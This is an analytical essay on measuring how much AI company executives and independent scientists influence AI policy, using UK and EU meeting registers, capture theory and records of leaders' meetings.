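# Measuring the Policy Influence of AI Company Executives and Independent Scientists

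## What counts as policy influence, and who counts as a builder or an outsider

Since 2023, governments in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have written their first rules for advanced AI models, the large systems that run products such as ChatGPT. The executives of the companies that build these models, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, have worked hard to shape those rules. So have scientists outside the companies, such as Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. People in both groups have met ministers, testified to legislatures, signed open letters and commented on drafts. Studies of who had more influence use meeting records, witness lists, citations in official documents, press quotations, comparisons of what people asked for with what they got, interviews with participants, and step-by-step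 histories of single provisions.

Different traces of policy influence measure different things. An executive may meet a prime minister often and change nothing, while a scientist who never meets a minister may reply to a public consultation with a definition that becomes law and determines which companies the law covers. A count of meetings would rank the executive far above the scientist, whose influence would appear in a history of the definition.

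### From access to influence

Policy reach is how far a person or group gets into policymaking, and it has four steps. Access is contact with decision-makers, such as a meeting or an invitation to testify. Voice is the chance to have an argument heard by them or by the public they answer to. Uptake occurs when the person or group's evidence, wording or proposals appear in an official document. Influence is a change in a decision that would not have happened without the person or group's action.

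Each step can happen without the next. A chief executive who announces a data centre with a minister has access, and the visit may well appear in an official list of meetings, but the two may never mention regulation.

Examples of people being heard without changing policy are just as easy to find. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Russell and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed it, and both testified to a US Senate subcommittee that July, but the idea went no further. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) quotes the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, as saying of a pause at that hearing, "I don't think it's going to happen."

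The best evidence of uptake without influence comes from US federal rulemaking, where agencies must consider public comments. Love, as reported in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that roughly two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies wanting a record that will stand up in court while still making their own decisions. Counting citations would therefore credit those groups with influence even when agencies rejected their comments.

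To say that a group influenced a decision is to make a claim about what officials would have decided without the group's involvement, which nobody can observe. Every method of measuring influence is a substitute for that missing comparison. Power can also operate without any of the four steps. Officials may drop a rule before any company has asked, because they expect companies to object or to invest elsewhere. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) mentions discussions among German authorities about withdrawing laws to keep the country attractive to technology companies. If those officials were acting on their own guess about what companies wanted, the companies influenced them without doing anything a researcher could count.

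### Lukes's three faces of power

In 1974, the political theorist Steven Lukes gave what has become a standard account of such cases. He described three faces of power. The first is winning decisions, where two sides openly want different things and the side that prevails shows its power. Robert Dahl used this idea in a 1961 study of New Haven, Connecticut. He checked whether a suspected ruling elite regularly won on the city's main issues, found that different groups won on different ones, and concluded that no single elite ruled.

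Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that powerful people can keep a grievance from becoming an issue, and that a study of open disputes will miss this. Such control of the agenda is called the second face of power. Lukes added a third, shaping what people want. If officials come to believe that nobody can slow AI development, none of them will propose slowing it, and no company will have to defeat such a proposal. Lukes thought this could happen without anyone intending it.

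Most counts capture at best the first face of power, because they depend on events that leave a record, such as a vote or an amended clause. A licensing scheme that no official ever drafted leaves no record, and when everyone in the room shares a belief, nothing marks where it came from. Meeting counts don't capture even the first face, since they record who attended but not who won.

Leach tries to study directly how beliefs are shaped. The study covers six Senate hearings on AI held in 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of recorded testimony, and identifies three widely shared ideas: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in line with American values. Leach reads these as industry ideas that senators adopted, but the evidence that they came from industry is thin. On inevitability, Leach pairs a remark by William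 Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA, that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", with one by Senator Cory Booker that uses the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. The talk of enormous benefits didn't come only from companies either. Russell, the Berkeley professor, put the cash value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. Shared language is good evidence that people think alike, but to find out who persuaded whom, a researcher needs to know when each person came to hold the belief, and for a belief this common it may be impossible to tell.

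### When a friendly rule is evidence of capture

Another shortcut starts from the outcome and works backwards: a rule suits the industry, so the industry must have got it written. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has spent much effort on showing why this does not follow. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define regulatory capture as the consistent or repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and toward the interests of the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should therefore supply:

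- an account of the public interest that is definite enough for a critic to show it wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Showing that an industry is happy with a rule does not establish any of these conditions. Companies can gain from a rule by coincidence, because officials made mistakes, because an agency gradually drifted, or because a rule that serves the public well also benefits them. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, add that public and industry interests may coincide on some points.

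Even a frank private letter can be weaker evidence of policy influence than it seems. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created a federal railroad commission, because the commission would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of regulatory capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one interested observer predicted capture. An AI executive's leaked email about a friendly regulator would need the same caution.

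The public interest condition causes the most trouble in AI policy. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests defining the public interest by the statutes the legislature has passed, so that capture means policy that serves industry instead of statutory intent. That works for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI models (models that can perform a wide range of tasks), because the code implements an existing law and a reader can compare the two. It does not help when the dispute is over what a new statute should contain, as it mostly has been in the United States and Britain.

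Other writers define capture far more loosely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines it as the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. By that definition, any successful lobbying campaign is capture. Birhane and colleagues sort the ways of capturing AI regulation into 27 mechanisms and find 249 instances in 100 news articles, though they say they are not measuring how much capture occurs. Carpenter and Moss accept that the strict definition will miss some real cases. It will miss nearly everything under Lukes's third face of power, since beliefs can spread without the intent that the definition requires. Influence is therefore the better thing to look for when comparing builders with outsiders, and any claim of capture needs further proof.

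### A coding rule for people

Any comparison also depends on who counts as a builder and who counts as an outsider. The rule below classifies each person as of the date of the meeting, hearing or quotation, because people move between the two groups.

| Group | Who belongs in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI company executives (builders) | Current leaders and official representatives of companies that develop advanced AI models | Sam Altman, OpenAI |
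| Other industry | Current leaders and representatives of other technology firms, and trade associations | Ben Colman, Reality Defender, a deepfake-detection firm |
| Independent scientists (outsiders) | Researchers whose main post is outside AI companies and who have no known company tie | Stuart Russell, UC Berkeley |
| Mixed group | Former employees of AI companies, founders who hold university chairs, academics with company posts | William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI |
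| Civil society | Advocacy groups and campaigning charities, whatever the training of their staff | Future of Life Institute |

The coder also notes the company, role and years for everyone in the mixed group. Three of the best-known commentators on AI risk and AI's limits show why these details are needed.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio for work on neural networks, worked at both Google and the University of Toronto from 2013. He left Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Newspapers quote him as an independent scientist, and since then he has been one in the sense that no company pays his salary. But much of his authority with politicians rests on his having worked for one of the largest builders. He belongs in the mixed group for both periods, before he resigned because he held both posts, and afterward because of his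 history at Google.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, founded a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016 and later co-founded a robotics firm. Leach codes him as "Academia, Tech Industry". Neither firm built large language models, and Marcus is among the most persistent critics of the companies that do. Recording only an "industry tie" would wrongly suggest that he sympathizes with OpenAI.

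Bengio is the hardest of the three to classify. He holds a chair at the Université de Montréal, founded the research institute Mila and co-founded a start-up, Element AI, which a larger software firm later bought. Leach gives him the same double label as Marcus. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that is building an AI system. According to Hemmadi's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (2026), the system is meant to act as a check on other models, and the organisation plans to grow to more than 200 staff. LawZero (2026) has since announced funding of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. Bengio also co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Yoshua Bengio*. He builds AI, advises governments on it and takes government money for it, but he sells nothing. It would be wrong to call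 him a company executive, and since 2025 at the latest it has also been wrong to call him an outsider with no stake in what governments decide.

Under a strict rule, then, none of these three famous outsiders would count as outsiders. That alone could decide a comparison, and the result of a recount of the Senate's witnesses depends on similar choices. The remedy is to report two totals, one for independent scientists alone and one that adds the academics from the mixed group. If builders rank above outsiders under one total but below them under the other, the data do not support a ranking.

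Civil society groups should be a separate category for a similar reason. They often cite scientists and sometimes employ them, but they campaign for positions, and a minister who meets with such a group does not necessarily hear about any research. Tran and colleagues separate universities, civil society organisations, businesses and trade associations in their study of comments on AI policy. A study that groups together everyone outside industry will overstate how often scientists met with policymakers.

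### Four rival explanations

Suppose a government adopts a rule that one of these groups had asked for. There are four ways it could have come about.

If the builders shaped a policy, its text should have moved toward the companies' request after they made it, and officials should have had no other reason for the change. The same test applies to the outsiders, with the scientists' proposal in place of the companies' request.

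A third possibility is that both camps wanted the same thing. At the Senate hearing of May 2023, Altman and Marcus both called for a new federal agency to oversee AI. Congress did not create one. If it had, a comparison of requests with outcomes would have given both camps full credit.

Lastly, governments may have followed their own aims, such as economic growth, national security or a lead over rival countries. This explanation is easy to overlook because it can produce all the signs of influence. Ministers who have already decided to act on catastrophic risk will invite scientists who warn about it, and ministers who want investment will invite executives. The meetings then follow from the policy, although they seem to come before it in the records. The test is whether officials held the position before the contact began. Even if they did, Lukes would point out that the companies may have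 helped to form the government's idea of its own interest years earlier.

Explanations can also combine, as when a government chooses the goal and companies soften the details. Preference attainment, which scores how close a final policy is to what a group asked for, cannot distinguish between the four explanations. Attributed influence, which uses participants' judgements of who mattered, is somewhat better at this. Process tracing, which checks the dated steps between a request and a decision, is better still where the documents survive.

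### The policies in dispute

- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which makes developers of the largest models report safety tests to the US government; President Trump revokes it in January 2025.
- **2 November 2023:** The UK launches its AI Safety Institute, which it renames the AI Security Institute in February 2025.
- **17 July 2024:** The new UK government promises legislation on the most powerful AI models, then delays the bill.
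- **1 August 2024:** The EU AI Act enters into force, with duties for general-purpose AI models that apply a year later.
- **29 September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a bill on safety duties for developers of the largest models.
- **10 July 2025:** The European Commission publishes the code of practice for general-purpose AI models.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, a narrower California law built on transparency and incident reports.
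- **December 2025:** New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act on large AI developers, and Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.

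## Meetings with ministers and commissioners in the UK and the EU

Most of the headline figures about technology companies and government are counts of meetings. These counts are popular because the data is free. UK departments publish their ministers' outside meetings every quarter, and the European Commission and the European Parliament publish theirs online. But even as a measure of access, these lists have gaps, which affect executives and scientists to different degrees.

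### What the UK returns record

A UK transparency return is a table that lists the minister, the date, the person or organisation met, and the purpose of each meeting. The main file for AI came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until the government dissolved the department in July 2026. *UK's AI strategy gains prominence with minister now at center of government* (Howse and Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, kept his job but now works in both the Cabinet Office and the business department. Anyone extending a count of meetings past July 2026 will probably have to combine two files.

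A separate file covers only a handful of senior officials. DSIT describes it as listing meetings held by the permanent secretary, who is the department's top civil servant, and the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who has the same grade. It also includes a few directors general, one grade down, but omits the officials who draft a bill or design a testing regime.

Special advisers, the political appointees who work most closely with ministers, have to publish their meetings with senior media figures, as DSIT's returns show, but not their meetings with companies. The Guardian's *Starmer adviser held 16 undisclosed meetings with top US tech bosses* reports that Varun Chandra, business aide to the then prime minister, Keir Starmer, met Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Apple and Meta between October 2024 and October 2025. They discussed AI and regulatory changes, and in one meeting Chandra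 offered to help an executive see the prime minister. Counts based on the returns leave out all of these meetings. Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) points out that ministers also don't have to report WhatsApp messages, emails or impromptu phone calls. Britain's statutory register of lobbyists covers only consultants who lobby for paying clients, and at most 4% of the organisations in the returns are on it.

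Meetings that are disclosed appear in the record months later. The table for October to December 2025 came out on 24 March 2026, so a meeting held on 2 October went unpublished for nearly six months. DSIT's index dates the next quarter's table to 3 July.

The entries describe each meeting's purpose briefly and sometimes contain errors. In the July–September 2025 table from DSIT (2025), the full description of one meeting with Anthropic is "Meeting to discuss AI." In the January–March 2025 table from DSIT (2025), a group of privacy and civil-liberties campaigners, including Big Brother Watch, appears beside a purpose about the UK Space Agency, which presumably belongs to another row. One meeting in the April–June table from DSIT (2025) has a 2023 date. The department fixes some mistakes. DSIT (2025) records a correction that moved a meeting with a drug-industry association from 1 April to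 31 March, and so into a different quarter.

The most serious problem for anyone counting meetings is that the number of rows per meeting varies. On 5 November 2025 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, held a roundtable for National Engineering Day, and the table lists all 20 participants in one row. On 26 November she discussed the Budget with industry, almost certainly at a single event, but the table uses ten rows, all giving the same purpose and two of them for the same software company. A count of rows would give the Budget discussion ten times the weight of the roundtable.

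Rows also tend to name institutions rather than people. The University of Toronto and Bengio's institute, Mila, both took part in the 5 November roundtable, but the table doesn't show whether Hinton or Bengio attended.

### Whom the large counts compare

The best-known count from these files, by the Guardian, found 639 ministerial meetings with technology firms in the two years to October 2025, more than 100 of them with Google, compared with 75 with child-safety groups. The firms averaged about six meetings a week, more than eight times as many as the child-safety groups.

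Those groups are campaigners, however, and the figures do not show how often ministers met scientists. They also combine all technology firms, most of which do not build advanced AI models. The count is good evidence that the industry found it easy to see ministers while Britain was putting its online safety law into practice, but it cannot be used to compare AI company executives with AI researchers.

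Other counts have no comparison group. *Revealed*, by Democracy for Sale, a newsletter that investigates money and influence in British politics, covered five companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft) in the second half of 2024. Ministers met their executives 90 times, and senior officials in two departments met them another 47 times. Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister "too cosy" with Google and Amazon* (2025) counted 15 meetings between Peter Kyle, Kendall's predecessor, and seven AI and technology companies from January to March 2025, up from ten the quarter before.

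Spotlight on Corruption's *Levelling the playing field* (2025) did look for academics among those who met ministers. Spotlight, an anti-corruption charity that campaigns for fairer access to ministers, examined meetings at six economic departments from January 2019 to June 2024 and during the first three months of the Labour government that followed. Spotlight on Corruption's *Levelling the playing field Appendices* (2025) breaks down the technology department's meetings from April 2023 to June 2024, counting each organisation at each meeting as one contact.

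| Group | Ministers' contacts | Of these, one-to-one | Senior officials' contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 2,071 (83%) | 431 | 145 (64%) |
| Academics and universities | 169 (7%) | 29 | 35 (15%) |
| Civil society | 74 (3%) | 23 | 31 (14%) |

Businesses had about 12 times as many contacts with ministers as academics did, and about 15 times as many one-to-one meetings. In Spotlight's list of the most frequent visitors, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and University College London each appear 14 times. Seven of DeepMind's meetings were one-to-one, compared with one of the university's. A seat at a roundtable is worth much less than a private conversation, since twenty people may have to share an hour.

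Academics had a larger share of contacts with officials than with ministers, and Cambridge had more meetings with officials than Google did. This is partly because the data on officials include the chief scientific adviser, whose job is to talk to scientists. In Labour's first three months in office, academics' share rose to 9% of ministers' contacts and 24% of officials' contacts.

Few of these contacts concerned AI models. The department was also responsible for drug research, space and telecoms, and AstraZeneca was its ministers' third most frequent visitor. Universities came to talk about their funding. Spotlight found academics mainly by searching names for words such as "university", "college" and "academy", which can miss scientists whom the department listed by name alone.

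Two counts from late 2026 focus on AI. Transparency International UK, which campaigns for stricter lobbying rules, counted AI-related lobbying of UK ministers, Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament, and found 42 instances in 2022 and almost 500 in 2025. Some of that growth may be relabelling, since a software company that came to discuss "digital" in early 2022 would probably have called it AI by 2025. Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* (2026) found that businesses accounted for 84% of ministers' meetings on data centres from July 2024 to June 2026. Ministers met two community groups and no environmental groups. Transparency International UK cites the same research but gives a figure of 79%, which is businesses' share of organisations rather than of meetings.

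Spotlight wants a pause on new AI data centres, and both groups have an interest in a lopsided result. Anyone can check their arithmetic against the government's own files, so this interest matters more for what they choose to count. A count of meetings about data centres will include many companies that build and finance them, and the people it shows to be missing are neighbours and environmentalists. It doesn't measure whether AI scientists were heard on the safety of models.

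### One minister's quarter, counted by hand

The DSIT (2026) file for October to December 2025 has 223 rows for five ministers. A count of all the rows would mostly cover drug companies, space firms and universities, so the count below uses only the 80 rows for Narayan, the AI minister. The first pair of columns treats each row as one meeting and assigns it to the group that made up most of the attendees. The second pair splits the eight rows that list several names, so that each attendee counts once.

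| Group | Rows | Share | Attendees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 7 | 9% | 7 | 5% |
| Other firms, investors, trade and professional bodies | 51 | 64% | 89 | 67% |
| Universities, research institutes and named scientists | 10 | 13% | 14 | 11% |
| Civil society | 7 | 9% | 18 | 14% |
| Public bodies and others | 5 | 6% | 5 | 4% |
| Total | 80 | | 133 | |

The developers were Meta, with two meetings, and Amazon Web Services, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, with one each. Google is an inference, because the 9 October row has no name in the online table, but Google appears in the stated purpose of a row with the same gap in the January–March 2025 table. A major company can easily be missing from a single quarter's file. Anthropic is missing from this one, though it had met the technology secretary four times at the start of the year.

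Splitting the rows by attendee raises civil society's share from 9% to 14%, almost entirely because of one roundtable on online safety with 11 campaigners. The developers' share falls from 9% to 5% because they always met the minister alone, so splitting added no rows for them. Counting attendees gives the most weight to groups invited in large numbers, although it looks fairer than counting rows.

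Industry's total share, which combines developers and other firms, is almost the same for rows (73%) as for attendees (72%). A campaign group could accurately report that nearly three-quarters of the AI minister's meetings were with industry, and a company could accurately reply that fewer than one in ten were with a developer of advanced models. Most of the other firms were chipmakers, data-centre companies and venture capital funds.

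Academics come out ahead of developers here, by ten rows to seven. That lead does not survive a strict reading of who is independent. Five of the ten rows are straightforward: two with Stanford University, and one each with the University of California, Berkeley, Mila and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute. The other five are doubtful:

- Fei-Fei Li is a Stanford professor who also runs an AI company, World Labs.
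- Jakob Foerster of Oxford, who has worked at Facebook's AI laboratory, came twice with Tim Rocktäschel, who has held a senior post at Google DeepMind alongside his chair at University College London.
- FutureHouse is a nonprofit laboratory that builds AI systems for scientific research.
- Simon Johnson appears without an affiliation and may or may not be the MIT economist of that name.

Without them, academics have five rows and developers have seven, or six if the unnamed visitor wasn't Google. Which group has more rows depends on how the coder treats people with ties to both, so the quarter's data don't support a ranking.

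Neither total reflects how senior the minister was. Narayan was a junior minister. Kendall, who ran the department, met Microsoft, Amazon and Meta during the same three months, and the only academic she saw alone was Li. The pattern was similar at the start of the year. On 10 February 2025, as leaders gathered for the AI summit in Paris, Kyle had separate meetings with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He saw Li the next day. Most of the academics who came to the department about AI that quarter, among them Wendy Hall of Southampton and Claire Craig of Oxford, met Kyle's junior minister, Feryal Clark. Two quarters are a small sample, but the pattern is consistent with Spotlight's larger sample, in which academics had a bigger share of officials' time than of ministers'.

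### What the meetings were about

Companies can reply to all these counts that governments also meet them about investment, public contracts and electricity, so the total number of meetings overstates how much time they spend discussing regulation with ministers.

The stated purposes of the meetings support this. UKTN's *DSIT officials met with Google, Anthropic to discuss AI in public services* (2025) found that officials met Google at least eight times in the last quarter of 2024, more than any other company. The purposes it quotes are about using AI in government. Of Narayan's 80 rows, 16 mention AI infrastructure, data centres or the zones the government has set aside for them. Five are about "UK Sovereign AI investments", and nine mention online safety.

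Only four of the AI minister's meetings are recorded as covering AI safety or regulation, the subject that matters most here. They were with one developer (OpenAI), one advocacy group (the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that researches and campaigns on catastrophic risk) and two academic institutions (Stanford and Mila). The OpenAI meeting was partly about infrastructure, and the Mila meeting was about the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science that Bengio chairs. Four meetings are too few to support a conclusion, but their mix is very different from the eight-to-one ratio in the Guardian's figures.

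In Kyle's meetings at the start of 2025, however, companies keep their lead. The 15 meetings that Tech.eu counted can be matched to rows in the department's table, and five of those rows mention policy or regulation. Hassabis and Altman each came to discuss "AI policy" among other things. Regulation was one of several topics listed for Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia, and Meta came to discuss online safety law. The other ten meetings were about the government's AI growth plan, investment, the use of AI in public services, or a partnership agreement with Anthropic. According to the table, no academic met Kyle alone that quarter to discuss AI policy or regulation. The closest was a roundtable on 20 March whose topics included regulation, and whose 30 guests included scholars from Stanford and other universities as well as executives from Google and Meta. Recounting by purpose therefore shrinks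 the companies' lead in both periods and reverses it in one.

Such a recount is reliable only if the published purposes of the meetings are, and there is one good check on them. Tech.eu's *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* (2025) used freedom of information law to obtain redacted documents about Kyle's meetings with Anthropic. The meetings covered the Paris summit and the direction of later ones, AI's energy needs, and the government's decision to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The published purposes for Anthropic's meetings mention none of these topics. The renaming moved the institute's public emphasis away from safety in general, yet someone who searched the returns for discussions of AI safety would not have found that conversation. However, Kyle was explaining a decision the government had made, so the conversation is not evidence that Anthropic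 had asked for the change.

Some of the stated purposes are too vague to show whether a meeting covered AI rules. In Narayan's quarter, 21 of the 80 purposes refer to the AI "ecosystem", which could include its rules. These cover four of the seven meetings with developers. In January 2026 an MP asked whether ministers had received representations from AI companies about the content or timing of the promised AI bill. Narayan replied that the government engages with a wide range of groups and publishes details of meetings in its quarterly returns, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page on Parallel Parliament, which republishes parliamentary records. None of the 223 rows in the return for the three months before the question mentions the AI bill.

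Transparency International UK used Scottish records to sort 103 AI-related lobbying meetings with ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament since 2022 by what the lobbyists argued for. In 63% of the meetings they argued for more use of AI or for the infrastructure behind it, and in 9% they discussed risks. This supports the companies' reply, since most of the lobbying was indeed about growth, but it also means that the politicians heard about AI mainly from people who wanted it to expand.

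The reply has limited force. If officials soften a rule because they fear losing an investment, the investment meetings contributed to that change, and leaving them out would hide the companies' strongest source of leverage.

### Commissioners and members of the European Parliament

The European Commission has published meetings with lobbyists since late 2014. The requirement first covered commissioners, their personal staff and the heads of departments, and in 2025 the Commission extended it to lower-ranking managers. Entries refer to a transparency register in which organisations declare their type, which makes the meetings easier to sort than in Britain. Transparency International EU's *Deep pockets open doors* (2024) puts the total at over 30,000 meetings. Digital policy was the most lobbied subject under the 2014–2019 Commission, with 3,363 meetings, and accounted for about a fifth of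 all meetings under the next Commission.

In 2019, the European Parliament began requiring the members who steer a bill through committee to publish their meetings, and in late 2023 it extended the rule to all members. National governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, are mostly not covered by either system. This is a serious gap for the AI Act, because some of the hardest bargaining over general-purpose AI models was between governments.

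Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate power in EU lawmaking, counted meetings on AI held in 2023, while the AI Act was in its final negotiations. Industry had 86% of the high-level Commission meetings. In the Parliament its share was 66%, up from 56% in 2019–2022. Members of the Parliament evidently heard from a wider range of people than commissioners did.

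The reply about investment and procurement is weaker here than in Britain. In 2023 the Commission's main business on AI was the Act, so a meeting on AI was more likely to be about regulation. However, the 86% covers all of industry. The Act also sets rules for AI in medical devices, recruitment and banking, which gave thousands of companies that don't build large models a reason to lobby. If Brussels resembled Narayan's diary, where industry had 73% of the rows and developers 9%, developers would make up a small part of the 86%. Their share was probably larger than that, because Google and Microsoft were frequent visitors in Brussels, but we cannot tell from the 86% how much larger.

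Transparency International puts civil society's share of meetings with the Commission that took office in December 2024 at 16%. The group campaigns for stricter lobbying rules in both Brussels and London. Its figure suggests that campaigners had a low share of meetings but, like the Guardian's comparison with child-safety groups, does not establish that scientists did too.

Scientists are also harder to find in such lists because the registers record only meetings with outsiders. Researchers who take a job at Britain's AI Security Institute, or whom the Commission appoints to help draft its code of practice, may talk to officials every week without appearing in a register. An executive usually has to meet a minister as an outsider, so each meeting is recorded. Companies also benefit from hiring former officials, whose contacts don't appear in any register of meetings. Spotlight found that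 AI companies had hired 38 ministers and senior civil servants.

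## Meetings with heads of government, and lobbying money

The most publicised meetings about AI since 2023 have been with presidents and prime ministers rather than ministers and commissioners. No single register covers leaders' meetings across countries, so researchers have to compile a record from press office statements and news reports.

### Who met the leaders

On 4 May 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, Vice President Kamala Harris and nine other officials met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. According to the White House's *Readout of White House Meeting with CEOs* (2023), President Biden dropped by to tell them that they must make sure their products are safe before releasing them. Hosts tend to portray themselves as in charge, but leaders can still use such meetings to pressure companies.

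Later that month, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together (UK government, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI*, 2023). Two days later he met Google's Sundar Pichai, and they discussed growth in the technology industry, among other subjects (UK government, *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai*, 2023).

Sam Altman of OpenAI was touring Europe by then. Courthouse News reported that he met Sunak and the leaders of France, Spain and Germany. MLex's *OpenAI's Altman embarks on global charm offensive with AI regulators* adds that he met the leader of Poland and, on 1 June, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Within days he had also talked to the leaders of India and South Korea, according to Quartz.

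Academics and critics of the industry had their own meeting with Biden in San Francisco on 20 June. A reporters' log kept by The American Presidency Project (2023), an archive of presidential documents, lists the guests. In *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2023) said he had also discussed AI with his council of science advisers earlier in the year. That November, at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Yoshua Bengio took on the review that became the International AI Safety Report. *Montreal's Bengio to lead international effort to study frontier AI* (Hemmadi, 2023) includes a photograph of Bengio with Sunak.

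The later meetings on record are mostly with executives. A readout from the Prime Minister of Canada describes Justin Trudeau's talks with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and four other technology chiefs. In June 2026 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, had a working lunch on AI with about a dozen executives in Évian, France. Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* (2026) names three of them, and the G7 Research Group calls the event the G7's first summit with chief executives. That September President Trump gave a lunch at the White House, and *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the guests.

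In the table, a dash means that the source names nobody from that group. "Mixed" marks academics with company ties.

| Date | Leader | AI company executives | Independent scientists | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Biden | – | Council of science advisers and other experts | Biden |
| 4 May 2023 | Harris, Biden | Altman, Amodei, Nadella, Pichai | – | The White House |
| 24 May 2023 | Sunak | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis | – | UK government |
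| 26 May 2023 | Sunak | Pichai | – | UK government |
| May 2023 | Macron, Sánchez, Scholz | Altman | – | Courthouse News |
| 1 June 2023 | Von der Leyen | Altman | – | MLex |
| June 2023 | Modi, Yoon | Altman | – | Quartz |
| 20 June 2023 | Biden | – | Jennifer Doudna, Rob Reich; Fei-Fei Li, Oren Etzioni (mixed) | The American Presidency Project |
| 2 November 2023 | Sunak | Several, at the same summit | Bengio (mixed) | Hemmadi |
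| 21 January 2025 | Trump | Altman, announcing the Stargate data-centre project | – | Televised |
| February 2025 | Trudeau | Amodei | – | Prime Minister of Canada |
| 4 September 2025 | Trump | Altman, Nadella, Pichai, Zuckerberg, at a dinner | – | Televised |
| 17 June 2026 | Trump, Macron and other G7 leaders | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis | – | Arab News |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump | Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Nadella, Pichai, Zuckerberg | – | Rugaber and colleagues |

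Under the strict rule, the table lists no independent AI researchers, even in the scientists' column. Li and Etzioni belong in the mixed group because Li had run AI research at Google's cloud business and Etzioni had founded several companies. Doudna is a chemist, and Reich is a political scientist. Biden's other guests that day came mostly from advocacy groups.

### Why such a table favours executives

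Part of this imbalance comes from publicity. A visit from a famous chief executive suggests investment and national importance, so leaders advertise it. Sunak's office issued statements on both of his May meetings, and Trump posted the seating chart of his September lunch. Axios' *New global order* (2026) describes photographs from Évian that showed Trump sitting between Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

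Scientists more often reach leaders through an adviser, a panel or an official post, and these rarely produce a dated photograph. Bengio's role at Bletchley, for example, takes up one row of the table, but the Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* notes that the UK supplied a secretariat for the review. The post therefore gave him civil servants to work with and governments waiting for the result. He was still presenting the review's findings in February 2026, when he opened a panel that included Singapore's digital minister, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026).

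In a newer case, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, launched a 13-member National Council on Artificial Intelligence in October 2026. *Federal government launches new national AI council* (Nichols, 2026) lists Bengio among the members, and *Carney will play active role in AI advisory council* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that Carney will help set its agenda. Bengio may now speak to Carney several times a year without news coverage of any of the conversations.

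People from industry also hold advisory posts. Another member of the Canadian council, Sanja Fidler, is a Toronto professor who also leads research at the chipmaker Nvidia, and the council includes business founders and investors. Executives can therefore advise governments through these less visible posts as well as in public meetings. Nobody knows how much of the imbalance would remain if leaders published their full diaries. Because they don't, the absence of Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell from the table is poor evidence that neither has met a head of government.

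### What the United States discloses

American records are the hardest to use because the United States has no general register of officials' meetings, and no federal law requires cabinet secretaries or senators to publish a list like the British one. The White House office that reviews draft regulations lists its meetings with outside groups, but it doesn't review executive orders or voluntary agreements, which have made up much of federal AI policy.

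The Secret Service logs visitors to the White House, but the president decides whether to publish most of the entries. A federal appeals court ruled in 2013 that freedom of information law does not cover records of visits to the president's own office. Barack Obama published most of the entries voluntarily. Trump ended the practice in 2017, Biden revived it in 2021, and Trump ended it again in 2025. A researcher could use the logs to compare visits by executives and scientists under Biden, but not to compare visits under Biden with those under Trump.

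Even complete White House logs record only visits to the building. Biden met Li and the others in a San Francisco hotel. *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has 'enormous promise'* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) reports that the day before, he attended a fundraiser co-hosted by Reid Hoffman, an early investor in OpenAI who sat on Microsoft's board. A study based on the logs would miss Biden's contact with both the scientists and the investor.

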